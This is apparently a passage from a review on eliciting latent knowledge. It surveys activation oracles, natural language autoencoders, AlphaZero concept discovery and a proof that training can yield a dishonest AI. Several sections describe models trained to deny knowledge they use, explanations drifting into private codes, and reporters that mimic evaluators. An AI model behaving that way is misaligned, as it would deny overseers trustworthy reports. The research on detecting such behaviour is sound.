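Later work on hidden knowledge has used similar facts. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model answered as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to get such secrets out was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which did not involve looking inside the model.

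Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal values. If *v* is a list of values from the model under study, they add it to the oracle's own values *h* at a placeholder in the prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖.

The oracle can then process *v* much like a word in the question. The researchers train it on about a million examples whose answers they know from the text, such as whether a review is positive or what instructions a model received. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal values. In the other tests, the secret was the user's gender or instructions hidden in code.

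Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. One model describes a list of internal values *h* in English, and a second model tries to reconstruct *h* from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction *ĥ* accurate, which the researchers measure as

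share of variation explained = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average of *h*. The systems they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This comes closer to testing for a mismatch, because nobody chooses the questions or categories in advance. If a model's internal states could not be described in English, the reconstruction should fail or the descriptions should turn into a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. After that, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. This is good evidence that English can express much of what a language model represents.

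A mismatch is still possible, however. Between 20% and 40% of the variation remains unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that is unimportant detail. The reconstructing model also starts as a copy of part of the model under study. If "diamond" meant something odd to the original, it would probably mean the same odd thing to the copy. The reconstruction would then succeed even if a human reader misunderstood the description.

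An accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions could be matched to the right internal state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same states. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify a state without telling a reader what kind of state it is.

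Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions reveal things a model cannot report itself. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, texts and asked for a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own internal values than from the text. This is a real case of latent knowledge, but all three categories are human concepts. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, but the vault's owners would have no stronger model to check against.

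Longer training sometimes made the descriptions less useful. Scores for the period of a book rose early and then fell, even as the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training can drop a fact from the description, even when the fact is present in the internal values, if it contributes too little to the reconstruction. Training could drop the diamond's location for the same reason if the location accounted for little of the variation in the predictor's state.

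*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes another difficulty, text inversion. An oracle may recover the original text from the model's internal values and answer the question by reading that text. In the vault example, the equivalent would be to reconstruct the video and report what a viewer would conclude from it, as a human simulator does. Such an oracle would pass any test in which the answer can be inferred from the text.

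An oracle may also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in the internal values and an oracle's ability to put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as a hidden trigger that a model cannot describe but other methods can detect.

### A proof that assumes shared concepts

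Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce a dishonest AI even when its concepts match ours. They represent a situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect chance events, the AI's decisions and its reward. In one example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but nobody records it, so the developers cannot check an answer about sunshine directly. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward.

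One diagram describes the real world and another describes the AI's beliefs. An answer about a variable *Y* is truthful if it gives the real value. It is honest if it gives the value *y* that maximises

*P*_AI(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes),

where *P*_AI is the probability according to the AI's own diagram. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their rare mistakes, his decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, and overrules a correct call. He too is honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations settle the answer, so rewarding true answers might seem enough to make such an AI honest.

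But such rewards don't guarantee honesty, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake in training. An AI that aims to match the evaluator's best guess earns the same reward as an honest one until it meets a situation where the evaluator is wrong. The theorem covers only training methods that could produce either AI. A penalty on length, or some tendency of gradient descent, might favour the honest AI. Mallen and colleagues used probes to show that training on ambiguous labels can lead to the truth, although the probes read a model's internal values and the theorem is about training on behaviour.

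Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty also depends on their assumption of shared variables. If the AI has no variable *Y*, the expression above has no value until someone supplies a function that calculates *Y* from the AI's own variables. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean if *Y* corresponded to nothing in the AI's model of the world. ARC avoids that case by assuming that a correct translation exists, but training still has to find it. A mismatch adds a second difficulty to the one in the theorem, because several functions might fit every training case and differ elsewhere.

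### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it couldn't pick up human concepts from human games or commentary. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal values. ELK needs translation in the same direction, from a model's internal values to human concepts.

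*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how well a short translation works. The researchers looked for a weighted sum of internal values, with as few weights as possible, that was higher when a human concept applied than when it did not. On new examples from one late layer, the sum was higher when the concept applied 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. Random weights would succeed about half the time on average.

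These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in chess. But the easiest concepts are a weak test because AlphaZero receives the positions of the pieces as input. AlphaZero and humans also play by the same rules on the same board, whereas a predictor might divide up the world in a way that has no equivalent for even basic human concepts.

### Teaching grandmasters

The same researchers also looked for concepts that people don't have. They published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones and looked for a list of weights *v* that minimises

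‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's internal values at step *t* of the preferred and the worse continuation. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimising it tends to leave few nonzero weights. The resulting *v* represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

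Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them with two tests. First, they used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one, and checked whether it improved on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they tried to reconstruct *v* from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games and from patterns typical of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

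Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The 2023 version of the study gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
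| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Based on the percentages and the number of puzzles, the four players together solved 13 of 52 before teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and all four received the same kind of teaching. Some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles in the second set or from learning to expect AlphaZero's style in general. One player found the right move for a concept before teaching but missed the right move on a new puzzle for the same concept afterwards. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

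It is also unclear how foreign the concepts were. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. In one example, AlphaZero moves its queen away from a promising attack on the king to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters could follow such plans once they saw them. The study kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, then tested whether humans could learn them, so it could hardly have found a concept beyond human understanding.

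For ELK, the study is mainly relevant to the proposal that people learn from AI and then label harder cases themselves. It shows that experts can sometimes learn to act on a machine's concept without anyone putting it into words. It doesn't show that they could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, or learn fast enough to keep up with training.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines need new words for concepts they don't share. A new word could teach a machine a precise human concept, or give people a name for one of the machine's. Natural language autoencoders take the opposite approach. They use ordinary English with no extra vocabulary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

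Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate two new words for a language model. One controls the length of the model's answers and the other makes them more varied. People can already describe both properties, so these examples show that a new word can give precise control, but not that it can convey an alien concept. New words would also do little for narrow elicitation, in which the question already uses familiar words. They would help more if people wanted to ask about things they had no concept for.

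### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines a predictor known to rely on non-robust features with a human question whose answer the researchers know but the labellers don't. Researchers could build such a test from existing methods.

Suppose a room contains either a cat or a dog, which later miaows or barks. A predictor sees a camera image of the room and learns to forecast the sound, without any labels for the animal. In easy cases, the image is an ordinary picture of the animal. In hard cases, it shows the other animal, but with a faint pattern that matches the one really there, as in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The predictor trains on both kinds of case, and it has to use the faint pattern to forecast the hard ones correctly.

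The researchers would first measure how much the predictor relies on the pattern, by reversing the pattern while leaving the visible animal alone and counting how often the forecast changes. They would also need to check that the predictor uses the same pattern in unaltered photographs. Otherwise it might be responding to a quirk of the network that produced the alterations, and Nakkiran's examples show that this can happen.

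People would then label the easy cases by looking at the pictures, and the researchers would train a reporter on those labels and the predictor's internal values. On the hard cases, a human simulator would name the visible animal, while a direct translator would name the real one. The researchers could score the reporter as Mallen and colleagues did, except that the ceiling would come from a reporter of the same size trained on the true answers to other hard cases. A low ceiling would suggest that the translation is too complicated for a reporter of that size. If the ceiling was high but the reporter trained on easy cases did badly, a reporter of that size could learn the translation, but training on easy cases would have failed to select it.

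A second predictor could receive a visible clue, such as a coloured mark in the corner, that was as reliable as the faint pattern. The labellers would still name only the animal they saw. If reporters did equally well with both predictors, people's inability to see the pattern would not explain why translation is hard.

This would still test an unfamiliar cue for a familiar fact. To test a difference in concepts, researchers could return to the Game of Life, where a computer can locate every glider exactly. They could train a network on the individual cells while showing the labellers only the number of live cells in each region. They could then train the reporter on cases where these totals make the answer clear, and test it on cases where the totals are misleading. By repeating the test with increasingly large objects, they could find out whether the direct translator becomes longer than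 the human simulator, as ARC fears.
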